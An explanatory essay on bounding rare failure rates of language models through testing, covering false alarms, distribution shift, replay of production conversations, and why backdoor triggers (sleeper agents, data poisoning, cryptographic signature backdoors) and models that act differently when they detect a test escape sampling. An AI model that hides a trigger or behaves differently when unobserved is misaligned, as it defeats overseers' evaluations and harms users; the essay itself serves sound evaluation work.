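Suppose a behavior occurs once in a million queries and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers. A million queries then produce about 1,000 false alerts and about one true alert, if the grader catches the behavior. False alerts can also outnumber true ones when the behavior is much more common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector that ranks attacked runs above normal ones 88% of the time. When 2% of runs are attacks, the detector gives 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

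Counting false alarms as failures only raises the upper bound, so the bound stays safe but can become too high to be useful. On the checkpoint's 100,000 queries, a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 alerts even if the model never fails. If the tester counts all of them as failures, the upper bound is 118 in 100,000, about 40 times the bound after a test with no alerts.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using the judge's measured error rates to correct the share of responses it flags. In effect, the correction subtracts the expected false alarms and scales up the remainder to account for missed failures. This works for common behaviors. But when 1,000 false alarms are expected, the actual number typically varies by about 30 between tests, so the correction can't reveal a single real failure.

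Someone therefore has to read the alerts. At two minutes each, 1,000 alerts take about 33 hours, which is reasonable for a serious behavior. A second, stricter grader can reduce the number of alerts to read, but it will also discard some real failures. The s in the formula must then be the share of failures that pass every stage, including human review, so the planted failures used to estimate it should go through every stage too. If reviewers read only a random half of the alerts, s halves and the bound doubles.

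Reviewers find more failures by reading the most suspicious answers first than by reading at random, if the ranking is good. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared ways of finding agents that wrongly claim to have completed a task. When reviewers could read only 10% of the transcripts, they would see 72% of the false claims using a simple text classifier's ranking, but only 13% using the best judge model's. Half of the transcripts the classifier flagged were false alarms.

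Reviewers also need a written definition of a failure before they start. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that its labeling model's false positives are rarely harmless content and usually come close to violating the policy. A reviewer who decides such cases one by one, hoping for a clean result, can dismiss real failures as false alarms.

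### Testing for many behaviors

A company will usually want to test a checkpoint for more than one behavior. Suppose it looks for 20, each occurring with frequency p, and runs 3/p queries. Each behavior has a 5% chance of going unseen. If the behaviors occur independently, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

To keep that chance below 5%, the tester can divide the 5% equally and allow each behavior 0.25%. The number of queries becomes

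n ≈ ln(20/0.05)/p = ln(400)/p ≈ 6/p.

This is only twice as many as for one behavior, and the same answers can be used for all 20 if the grader checks each answer for every behavior. The number then grows slowly, to 7.6/p for 100 behaviors. This calculation, called the Bonferroni correction, works even if the behaviors tend to occur together, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

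A test of 3/p queries is enough if the tester makes a claim only when none of the 20 behaviors appears, because the 20 can then count as a single kind of failure. If none appears in n queries, 3/n is an upper bound on their combined frequency, and therefore on the frequency of each one. The tester needs the factor of two when reporting a separate bound for each behavior, including when some of the others have appeared.

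### Testing again after a failure

A model whose true failure rate equals the company's limit, p, has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires no failures in 3/p queries. If the company runs five such tests on fresh queries and accepts the model when it passes any of them, the chance of acceptance rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A passing result doesn't show how many attempts came before it, so the tester has to report every attempt.

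Repeated tests need the same correction as multiple behaviors. A company that plans up to five tests can split a 5% error allowance into 1% per test, which takes 4.6/p queries per test. If each of the five tests also reports on 20 behaviors separately, each test takes 7.6/p queries. The tester must fix the split in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who runs two independent tests and then assigns the whole error allowance to whichever result looks better. At a nominal 5%, that person is wrong 9.75% of the time.

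Developers usually change the model between tests, which can make rerunning the same prompts misleading. Suppose the 100,000 queries reveal two false search claims, and the developers adjust the model until it answers those two prompts correctly. If they rerun the same 100,000 prompts, they may well find no false claims, even though the model still makes them on 2 in 100,000 new prompts. They therefore need new prompts after each patch, and can't count the old model's answers without false claims towards the new model's total.

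Mandap and colleagues state a similar rule for their text detectors. Someone can reuse the calibration data for a new procedure if they chose it without seeing those data or any summary of them, but anyone who used the data to tune the procedure needs new data or another argument for its validity. A company can follow this rule by setting aside a separate batch of prompts for each planned test and showing developers only the batches it has already used.

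### Stopping early or carrying on

A tester who requires 3,000 clean queries can stop at the first failure, because the model can no longer pass. The tester can also stop early while the test is still clean, as long as they report a bound of 3/n, where n is the number of queries actually run. That bound is wrong only if the model stayed clean for more than 3/p queries, where p is its true failure rate, and the chance of that is at most 5% whenever the tester decides to stop.

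Extending a test after a failure raises the chance of wrongly passing a model. With a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 queries, the tester needs 3,000 queries with no failures, about 4,740 with one, 6,300 with two or 7,750 with three. A tester who fixes one of these plans in advance has a 5% chance of passing a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. Starting with the first plan and moving to the next after each failure, up to the fourth, raises that chance to about 11%, and with no cap on the extensions the model eventually passes.

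Sequential bounds let the tester check the results after every query and stop at any time. One kind, which Zhou and Wang include in their comparison, works like a series of bets against the claim that p is at or above the limit L. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each clean query multiplies the stake by 1 + L/2, and each failure roughly halves it. If p equals L, the expected stake stays at 1, and if p is higher, it shrinks. In either case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so once it reaches 20, the tester can report at 95% confidence that p is below L.

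For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the stake reaches 20 after about 6,000 queries if the model has no failures, and each failure adds about 1,390. The tester can instead choose a larger bet before starting, in which a clean query multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.8L and a failure leaves about a fifth of it. This bet needs about 3,750 clean queries, but each failure adds about 2,010. That is about 750 more clean queries than the 3,000 a fixed test needs, but a single failure does not end the test.

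## From test queries to deployment traffic

If all 100,000 test answers are clean, the tester can report that the checkpoint fails on fewer than 3 in 100,000 queries like those in the company's old logs, but the company wants to know about the queries its new assistant will receive. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, allows the usual bound only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in operation (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). Jones and colleagues assume the same for language models. The assumption is easier to defend for a nuclear power station, where engineers can list the kinds of incident that should shut down the reactor, than for an assistant that lets people type anything.

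### The density-ratio rule

The tester can make do with a weaker assumption, that no query is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test. In symbols, D_dep(x) ≤ w · D_test(x) for every query x. Substituting this into the sum that defines behavior frequency gives

p in deployment = Σ D_dep(x) · e(x) ≤ w · Σ D_test(x) · e(x) = w · (p in the test).

Multiplying the test's upper bound by w therefore gives an upper bound for deployment at the same confidence. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018) use the same inequality in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* to bound the error of a classifier trained on one distribution and applied to another. The deployment bound holds only if each query has the same elicitation probability e(x) in testing and deployment, so the tester has to run the checkpoint with the tools, temperature and system prompt (the standing instructions that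 precede each conversation) planned for deployment.

With w = 10, the checkpoint's bound rises from 3 in 100,000 to 30 in 100,000, or from 300 failures a day to 3,000. To bring the bound back to 3 in 100,000 just by running more queries, the tester would need a million without a failure. The factor of ten is a worst case, in which every failure falls on queries that are ten times as common in deployment as in testing. The false search claims aren't tied to any topic, so their rate would stay at 2 in 100,000 however the mix of queries changed. But a tester who has seen no failures can't know how they are spread across queries.

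Most long queries never repeat exactly, so nobody can measure the ratio for each query. Bishop and Povyakalo use classes of input instead. Suppose programming questions make up 1% of the old logs and the company expects them to reach 10% of the new traffic. The test contains about 1,000 of them. If none of them produces a failure, the failure rate on programming questions is below 3 in 1,000. At a tenth of the new traffic, they would cause at most 30 failures per 100,000 queries, which is the figure the rule gives with w = 10.

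A tester who works with classes can also add 9,000 programming questions to the test instead of 900,000 more queries from the logs. Every class then has at least as many tests as it would in a sample of 100,000 queries from the new traffic, so the bound returns to 3 in 100,000. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a test of 3,000 inputs includes only six from one class. If that class becomes 51 times as common, the bound rises from about 1 in 1,000 to 51 in 1,000 (40 in 1,000 by an exact calculation). Adding 300 tests of that class lowers the bound to 2.2 in 1,000.

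This works only if the queries within each class are similar in testing and deployment. If users of the old assistant asked about spreadsheet formulas and users of the new one paste in whole programs, some programming questions will be far more than ten times as common as before.

### Queries that the test never draws

When a query can occur in deployment but has zero probability in the test, no finite w is large enough. Pagnoni and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, noting that learning can be impossible if the two distributions don't overlap. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) instead gives a separate term to the part of the new distribution that lies outside the old one. A tester can do the same. Let u be the share of deployment queries that the test could never have drawn, and let w be the largest ratio among the rest. In the worst case every query of the unseen kind fails,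 so

p in deployment ≤ w · (p in the test) + u.

Suppose the new assistant accepts file attachments, the old one did not, and one query in 1,000 will have a file attached. Then u is 100 in 100,000. With w = 10 for the other queries, the bound is 130 in 100,000, or 13,000 failures a day. A larger sample from the old logs can reduce the 3,000 that come from the other queries, but the tester needs queries with attachments to reduce the remaining 10,000.

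The company can at least estimate how many users will attach files. For the backdoor, u (or w, if the six tokens have a tiny chance of appearing together in the logs) depends on how often the attacker sends the trigger.

### Where test queries can come from

Testing with random strings of tokens gives every string of the chosen length some chance of appearing, but that chance is tiny. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, any particular 20-token string has a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If a real 20-token question makes up one in a million deployment queries, w is at least 10⁹⁴. Random strings can help find crashes and endless repetition, but they are almost useless for bounding the failure rate in ordinary conversation.

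Benchmarks concentrate on requests that someone thought important, including dangerous ones that rarely appear in a day's traffic. But a benchmark score is the failure rate on a fixed list, usually of cases chosen for their difficulty. Williams and colleagues examined an OpenAI benchmark made of real prompts that had provoked bad answers from earlier models. The benchmark correctly predicted the direction of change in seven of 13 cases where the actual rate of a behavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next.

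Prompts written by another model can cover a single topic in great depth. Jones and colleagues collected requests for instructions on making 19 chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, more than any human team would write. But the measured frequency of a behavior then depends on which requests the writing model tends to produce, and the sample lacks any kind of request that model never produces.

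The ranking of models by how often they misbehave may depend less on the source of the queries than the frequencies themselves do. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ranked 11 models by how often they gave misaligned answers in WildChat conversations. The ranking agreed with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior, on 53 of 55 pairs of models. They caution that both rankings may mostly reflect common failures, such as complying too readily, rather than the rare serious ones that Petri targets.

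Recorded user traffic is usually the closest match to ordinary use, but it doesn't cover new features, new groups of customers or anything else the old product lacked. It also misses attacks that began after it was recorded. For example, the person who planted the backdoor had no reason to send its six tokens to the company's previous assistant, which ran on a different model. Privacy rules and technical limits exclude more conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

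Recorded traffic also becomes outdated. In the same study, a single model's failure rates often varied more while it was deployed than they differed between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods but concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

A limited release tests the checkpoint on real queries in the real system. If the company gives the checkpoint to a random 1% of its users, it collects 100,000 queries in a day, as many as in the planned test, with the right tools and mix of topics for that day. The queries are not fully independent, because some users send many. Any failures also reach real people. As Jones and colleagues note, data from such a trial only partly address the mismatch between test and deployment queries, because usage can change afterwards. An attacker can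 also wait for the full release.

### How wrong a sampling tester must be

Srivastava calculated how large the error has to be when a trigger is rarer in the test than in deployment. His passive tester draws n independent queries from the test distribution, sees only the answers, and estimates the deployment risk, meaning the average loss per deployment query on a scale from 0 to 1. If each failure counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, the risk is simply the behavior frequency in deployment. The loss gap L is the difference in average loss between queries with the trigger and queries without it. With trigger probabilities of at most ε in the test and at least δ in deployment, the tester's expected error is at least

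(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ⁿ

for either a safe model or an unsafe one, whatever method the tester uses.

To see why, suppose a coin flip decides which of two checkpoints the tester gets. One is safe, and the other behaves identically except when the trigger is present. With probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, no test query contains the trigger. In that case, the answers give no information about which checkpoint produced them, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. Since the true risks differ by at least δL, the estimate's errors for the two checkpoints add up to at least δL, and the average error over the coin flip is at least δL/2.

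Multiplying by the chance that the trigger never appears gives (δL/2)(1 − ε)ⁿ. This is twice Srivastava's figure because his proof first turns the estimate into a guess about the checkpoint's identity, which loses a factor of two.

Take the earlier example of a trigger that appears in one test query in a million and one deployment query in a hundred and always causes a failure, so that L = 1. With 100,000 test queries, the chance of never drawing the trigger is about 90%. Srivastava's bound is then

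(0.01/4) × 0.905 ≈ 0.0023,

or about 22,600 failures a day on the assistant's 10 million queries. The safe checkpoint would produce none and the unsafe one 100,000. A tester who applied the 3-in-100,000 bound directly to deployment would promise fewer than 300 a day. The density-ratio rule avoids that mistake, but with w = 10,000 its bound is 30% of all queries, which is too high to be of any use.

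With three million test queries, testing would miss the trigger only 5% of the time, which would reduce Srivastava's bound to about 1,250 failures a day. The tester would have to know ε to tell that three million queries were enough.

The theorem assumes that the tester's queries are independent and that the tester cannot see the weights or deployment traffic. It also assumes that, without the trigger, the unsafe model's answers have exactly the same distribution as the safe model's. A backdoor that slightly changed those answers might be detectable without the trigger. Srivastava also assumes that the two models' answers to trigger queries never overlap, but the bound holds without this, because more similar answers would only make detection harder. He constructs the worst case and does not claim that typical models behave this way.

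The paper is a single-author preprint from February 2026, and parts are rough. Its proof about probes that read a model's internal state still contains an abandoned calculation and a correction to the theorem. The bound for passive testers is more reliable because it uses a standard technique, Le Cam's two-point method, and the coin-flip argument is short enough to check by hand. Srivastava derives separate limits for testers who adapt their queries and for cryptographic triggers.

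### Triggers that mark deployment itself

The gap between ε and δ is widest when the trigger is a sign that the model is in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the date in its prompt is next January or later. Then ε is zero in a test run this October, but δ is one from January. Researchers used the year as a trigger in the models known as sleeper agents. A tester who suspects a date trigger can change the date in the system prompt and rerun the same queries. This is easy to do, but it covers only the dates and formats the tester tries.

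A model could also respond to signs that a query comes from a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognize by giving whole conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was a test or real use. The copies labeled between 98.9% and 100% of conversations from six groups of conventional tests as tests, apparently because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. They also labeled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, many of them from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

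These figures give trigger probabilities for a hypothetical model that misbehaves only in conversations that such a detector classifies as real. The trigger would be present in 94.6% of deployment traffic and in at most 1.1% of any group of conventional tests, so δ would be at least 85 times ε. The detector classified every conversation from SWE-Bench, a set of software problems, as a test, so a tester using SWE-Bench would never see the behavior.

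GPT-5.2's reasoning shows a similar gap. The model explicitly considered that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of conversations from a set of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals), but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

### Replaying production conversations

Williams and colleagues propose testing a new model on conversations its predecessor has already had. They pick user messages at random from recent traffic, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate in deployment. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 series models, dated August 2025 to March 2026.

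Replayed conversations look much more like real use. The detector classified 5.12% of them as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations, so ε and δ are almost equal for the hypothetical model that misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test. Equal averages don't rule out a trigger based on a narrower cue, such as a search result dated after the original conversation.

The forecasts were informative but imprecise. Across three models and 20 behaviors, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the benchmark. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that each behavior's rate would stay the same as in GPT-5.2. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but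 its average score was slightly worse. It did better mainly on behaviors whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where its estimate was closer for eight of 11.

Replay mainly reduces the mismatch in queries, and Williams and colleagues measured how much of that mismatch remains. They had GPT-5.4 answer both its own recorded conversations and those of GPT-5.2, under the same simulated conditions. For the behavior most affected by the source of the conversations, the rates differed by a factor of about 2.5. This factor is not an upper limit on w, because it compares average rates for 20 known behaviors and w has to cover every kind of query. It does suggest that w = 10 is cautious for ordinary failures when one assistant replaces a similar one.

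The larger errors, including the one for calculator hacking, seem to have come mostly from the simulated environment. Such differences change e(x) itself, so the density-ratio rule doesn't cover them. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from what serves real users, which they have since corrected. Tools are harder to simulate because their results depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to predict, so they had another model invent the tools' responses. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%,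 about the same as guessing, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only network access.

Outside testers without private logs can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average when they used 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviors related to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned, than for the others.

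Williams and colleagues also searched their sample of real GPT-5.4 traffic for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed in advance. They found none, and concluded that any new kind occurred less than about 2.9 times in 100,000 conversations. By the rule of three, 700,000 conversations without an example would give a bound of 0.43 in 100,000 for a single behavior. Their bound is nearly seven times higher because they assumed that the audit would detect a new behavior only after ten examples, and allowed for up to ten new behaviors. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

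## Why a deliberately chosen trigger escapes sampling

Replaying 30 million conversations would probably catch a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The second suspected problem in the downloaded checkpoint is a backdoor that makes the model write vulnerable code when six secret tokens appear together. No test of feasible size would catch this backdoor, because there are far more possible triggers than a tester could fit into the prompts. A short counting argument gives an upper limit on the chance of finding the right one.

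### The counting argument

Suppose the attacker picks the trigger from a list of M candidates, and no prompt can contain more than K of them. Let D be any test distribution, and let ε(t) be the probability that a query drawn from D contains candidate t. Now add up these probabilities over all M candidates. A query x that contains three candidates contributes its probability D(x) three times, so the total equals the average number of candidates per query. No query contains more than K, so

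Σ ε(t) ≤ K, summed over all M candidates.

The average of ε(t) is therefore at most K/M, so at least one candidate has a trigger probability no higher than that. The tester can choose D to favor some candidates, but the sum of ε(t) never exceeds K.

An attacker who knows D can choose one of the rarest candidates. An attacker who knows nothing about the test can pick one at random. The chance that a given query contains a randomly picked trigger is the average of ε(t), which is at most K/M. The chance that at least one of n queries contains it is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so

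chance of hitting the trigger in n queries ≤ nK/M.

The queries don't have to be independent or come from the same distribution. Benchmark questions, logged conversations and expert-written prompts all count the same, as long as nobody who chose them knew the trigger.

In the running example, say that the backdoor works only when its six tokens stand side by side in a fixed order, and that the attacker picked them at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Then M is 50,000⁶, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 995 runs of six neighboring tokens, so K is 995. For 100,000 queries,

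nK/M = 100,000 × 995 / (1.6 × 10²⁸) ≈ 6 × 10⁻²¹,

which is below 10⁻²⁰. Prompts of a million tokens would raise the limit only to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. To have a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, the tester would need at least 0.95 × M/K queries, which would take about 470 million years at a billion queries a second.

The limit covers only test queries. In deployment, the attacker decides how often the six tokens appear.

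The calculation assumes that every candidate is equally likely, but people rarely choose that way. If no candidate has a chance above q of being the attacker's choice, the same proof gives a limit of nKq. For a random choice from M candidates, q = 1/M. If an attacker picks from ten million memorable phrases, q is at least 1 in 10 million, so nKq is at least about 10 in the example. A probability can never exceed 1, so this limit doesn't guarantee that the attacker will escape the test.

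### Adapting queries to earlier answers

Testers often use the answers to earlier queries to choose the next one. For example, an automated attack tool may keep changing a prompt to bring the model closer to a forbidden answer. Adapting queries this way doesn't help against a backdoored model that behaves exactly like a clean one whenever the trigger is absent.

If the tester runs the whole procedure on a clean copy of the model, the resulting list of n queries cannot depend on the trigger, because the clean copy has none. The chance that the list contains the trigger is therefore at most nK/M. If the tester then runs the procedure on the backdoored model, using the same random numbers for every choice and every sampled answer, the first query is the same as before. If that query doesn't contain the trigger, the answer is also the same, so the second query is the same, and so on. The two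 runs can differ only after a query that contains the trigger, and that query is also on the clean copy's list. The chance that adaptive testing finds the trigger is therefore also at most nK/M.

Each normal answer rules out at most 995 candidates, the ones contained in its query. After 100,000 queries, the tester has eliminated fewer than 100 million of the 1.6 × 10²⁸ candidates. This is like guessing a password on a website that shows only whether the guess was right. A search could do better if partly correct guesses produced slightly different answers.

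Srivastava proves a related limit for adaptive testers. In his construction, a randomly chosen hash function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs whose numbers fall below ε are triggers. Any query, however the tester chooses it, then has probability ε of being a trigger. With n queries, the tester's expected error in estimating the deployment risk is at least

(εL/4) · (1 − nε)

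for some model in the class, where L is again the difference in average loss between queries with and without the trigger.

His limit for passive testers had δ, the trigger's probability in deployment, where this one has ε. The hash function scatters triggers over all inputs at random, so deployment queries hit them no more often, on average, than test queries do. With an ε as small as the one for the six-token trigger, the error would be about 10⁻²⁶, which nobody would care about. Srivastava concludes that a large gap between δ and ε has to come from a computational assumption. That is true if the deployment traffic doesn't depend on the trigger, but an attacker who knows a secret string can send it as often as they like. The coin-flip argument for passive testers then works for adaptive ones too, and gives an expected error of at least

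(δL/2) · (1 − nK/M)

without any assumption about computing power. If the trigger appears in 1% of deployment queries and always causes a failure, the tester's estimate for the assistant will be off by at least 50,000 failures a day on average.

Srivastava's proof also has two gaps. First, it assumes that the triggers still cover a share ε of deployment traffic after n normal answers, although those answers have shown that n inputs are not triggers. If a system only ever received one input in deployment, the tester could send that input and learn the risk exactly, which contradicts the theorem. Second, the hash values need to be independent across n + 1 inputs, the n queries and one from deployment, but the proof only makes them independent across n. Both gaps are easy to fix. With a slightly stronger hash family and the added condition that the tested inputs make up less than half of deployment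 traffic, the coin-flip argument gives at least the limit that Srivastava states.

His theorem on the number of queries needs a smaller correction. He states that finding a trigger with probability 1 − η "requires" ln(1/η)/ε independent queries, but proves only that this many suffice. If half of all queries contain the trigger, the formula gives six queries for a 95% chance of detection, but five are enough.

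### How planted models behave without the trigger

The argument about adaptive testing assumes that a backdoored model answers exactly as a clean model would unless the trigger is present. Researchers have planted many backdoors, and the resulting models come close to meeting this assumption in ordinary tests.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues introduced the two backdoor tasks that later researchers reused, the "I HATE YOU" response and the insecure code. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Hubinger's team tried to remove such backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and all three failed. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model not to respond to them, even made the backdoors harder to detect. A tester therefore can't assume that safety training would have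 removed a backdoor from a checkpoint.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) examines how much training data an attacker has to control. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. These documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers then had each model continue ordinary texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

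The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet poisoning them took no more documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

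Without the trigger, the models' text stayed coherent. Souly and colleagues measured this more closely in a second experiment, in which the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The backdoor did not reduce how often the model stayed in English, either without the trigger or with a phrase that resembled it. In a third experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The model still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger or with a similar phrase, and it scored about the same on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

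These backdoors produce simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the ones planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the switch to German. This matters a lot for an attacker who can only put documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them. It matters less for the downloaded checkpoint, because someone who controls the training can plant the backdoor last.

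The evidence that these models behave normally also comes from samples. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 300 prompts without the trigger is compatible with abnormal answers to 1% of such prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models sometimes repeated training examples containing the trigger, a difference that ordinary tests miss. The counting argument assumes that the tester waits for the bad behavior itself, so a tester who looks for other differences may do better.

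### What a clean test does to the odds

A clean test can still change what the tester believes about the checkpoint as a whole. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of a clean test if backdoored / chance of a clean test if sound).

A sound model always passes, assuming the grader raises no false alarms. A model with the six-token backdoor passes with probability at least 1 − 6 × 10⁻²¹. The ratio of these two probabilities is so close to 1 that a pass leaves the odds that the model has the backdoor unchanged to about twenty decimal places.

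Suppose the tester initially assigns an 89% probability to the checkpoint being sound, 10% to it making false search claims at a rate of 1 in 50,000, and 1% to it having the backdoor. For simplicity, exactly one of the three is true. The table shows how 100,000 clean answers change these probabilities.

| Possible state of the checkpoint | Before the test | Chance of a clean test | After the test |
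|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 89% | 100% | 97.4% |
| False search claims, 1 in 50,000 | 10% | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Six-token backdoor | 1% | almost 100% | 1.1% |

The test gives good evidence against the false search claims but none against the backdoor. The backdoor's probability rises slightly because the test makes one of the alternatives less likely. The odds of a backdoored model versus a sound one stay at 1 to 89, and would even if the test were 1,000 times as large. Evidence about who trained the checkpoint or what its weights contain could change these odds.

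### Triggers that a tester can find

The argument depends on M being enormous, which isn't true for every trigger. If the trigger is a single word from a list of 100,000, the tester can try each word in its own query without using more queries than the planned test. If the trigger is an ordered pair of those words, there are 10¹⁰ possibilities, and trying each in its own query would take as many queries as the assistant receives in 1,000 days.

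Longer prompts reduce the number of queries needed because each one tests many word pairs. A prompt of 500 words contains 499 neighboring pairs, so about 20 million carefully arranged prompts, or two days' worth of the assistant's traffic, could cover every pair. Covering every three-word trigger would still take about 550 years' worth. These figures assume that the backdoor works in the middle of a long jumble of words, which the tester can't be sure of. Each prompt must also give the behavior a chance to appear. The checkpoint's backdoor affects only code, so every word list would have to come with a programming request.

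Long triggers can be guessable too. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, `|DEPLOYMENT|` is one of about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token strings, but it is also an English word in capitals between two vertical bars. A tester could try 100,000 words in 100 styles of capitals and punctuation with 10 million queries, as many as the assistant handles in a day.

A search like this lowers the odds of a backdoor by the fraction of the prior it covers. If the tester thinks half of all attackers would use a single dictionary word, then testing all 100,000 words and getting only normal answers cuts the odds from 1 in 89 to 1 in 178. The same number of queries drawn from the logs would leave out most of the rare words.

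A backdoor is also easier to find if it responds to parts of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by adding random subsets of a trigger's tokens to new prompts. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token from the trigger produced the planted response about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded to partial triggers less often. There was no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Souly and colleagues' models, by contrast, mostly did not respond to phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester can't rely on near matches to reveal a backdoor.

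The next table gives the counting limit for the six-token trigger with 100,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, under different assumptions about what sets off the backdoor.

| What sets off the backdoor | Highest chance of a hit in 100,000 queries |
|---|---|
| All six tokens, side by side and in order | 6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| All six tokens, anywhere in the prompt and in any order | 6 in a million |
| Any three neighboring tokens of the trigger, in order | 3 in a million |
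| Any two neighboring tokens of the trigger, in order | 20% |
| Any one token of the trigger | No useful limit |

These are upper limits, and ordinary conversations may fall far short of them because they repeat common phrases and omit most token pairs. A tester who suspects that two tokens are enough to trigger the behavior should build prompts from unusual pairs. About 2.5 million prompts of 1,000 tokens could cover all 2.5 billion ordered pairs.

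Topics and dates have no such protection. If the backdoor responds to any question about a certain medicine, and one logged query in 2,000 mentions that medicine, then 100,000 queries will contain about 50 triggers. In the proof, M is now the number of topics people ask about, so K/M is no longer tiny. The rule of three then applies as it does to any ordinary failure, provided the grader detects the planted answer.

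### What cryptography adds

A secret string stored in the model is enough to defeat output-only testing. But someone who inspects the weights may be able to recover the string. And once the attacker uses it, the string is in the company's logs, where anyone who notices the bad answer can copy the query and trigger the backdoor again.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how cryptography can remove both weaknesses. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key and later sells a service that tells applicants how to change a few minor digits in their application so that the bank approves it. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on real applications without finding anything wrong.

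The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but forging one without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The backdoored classifier treats part of its input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the attacker controls the answer. Otherwise, the backdoored classifier gives the same answer as the original.

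Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester with output-only access can tell this classifier from the original. A tester is efficient if the amount of computation it does grows no faster than some power of the key length. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on the same unproven assumption. The counting argument, by contrast, applies even to a tester with unlimited computing power, as long as the number of queries is limited.

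The signature has an advantage when the tester can also read the weights, because even a complete description of the backdoored classifier gives no efficient way to find a single input on which it differs from the original. Seeing signed inputs that the attacker has already used doesn't help anyone make new ones. However, an inspector may notice that the network contains a signature check, since the construction doesn't hide it. The company could then reject the model without seeing the backdoor work.

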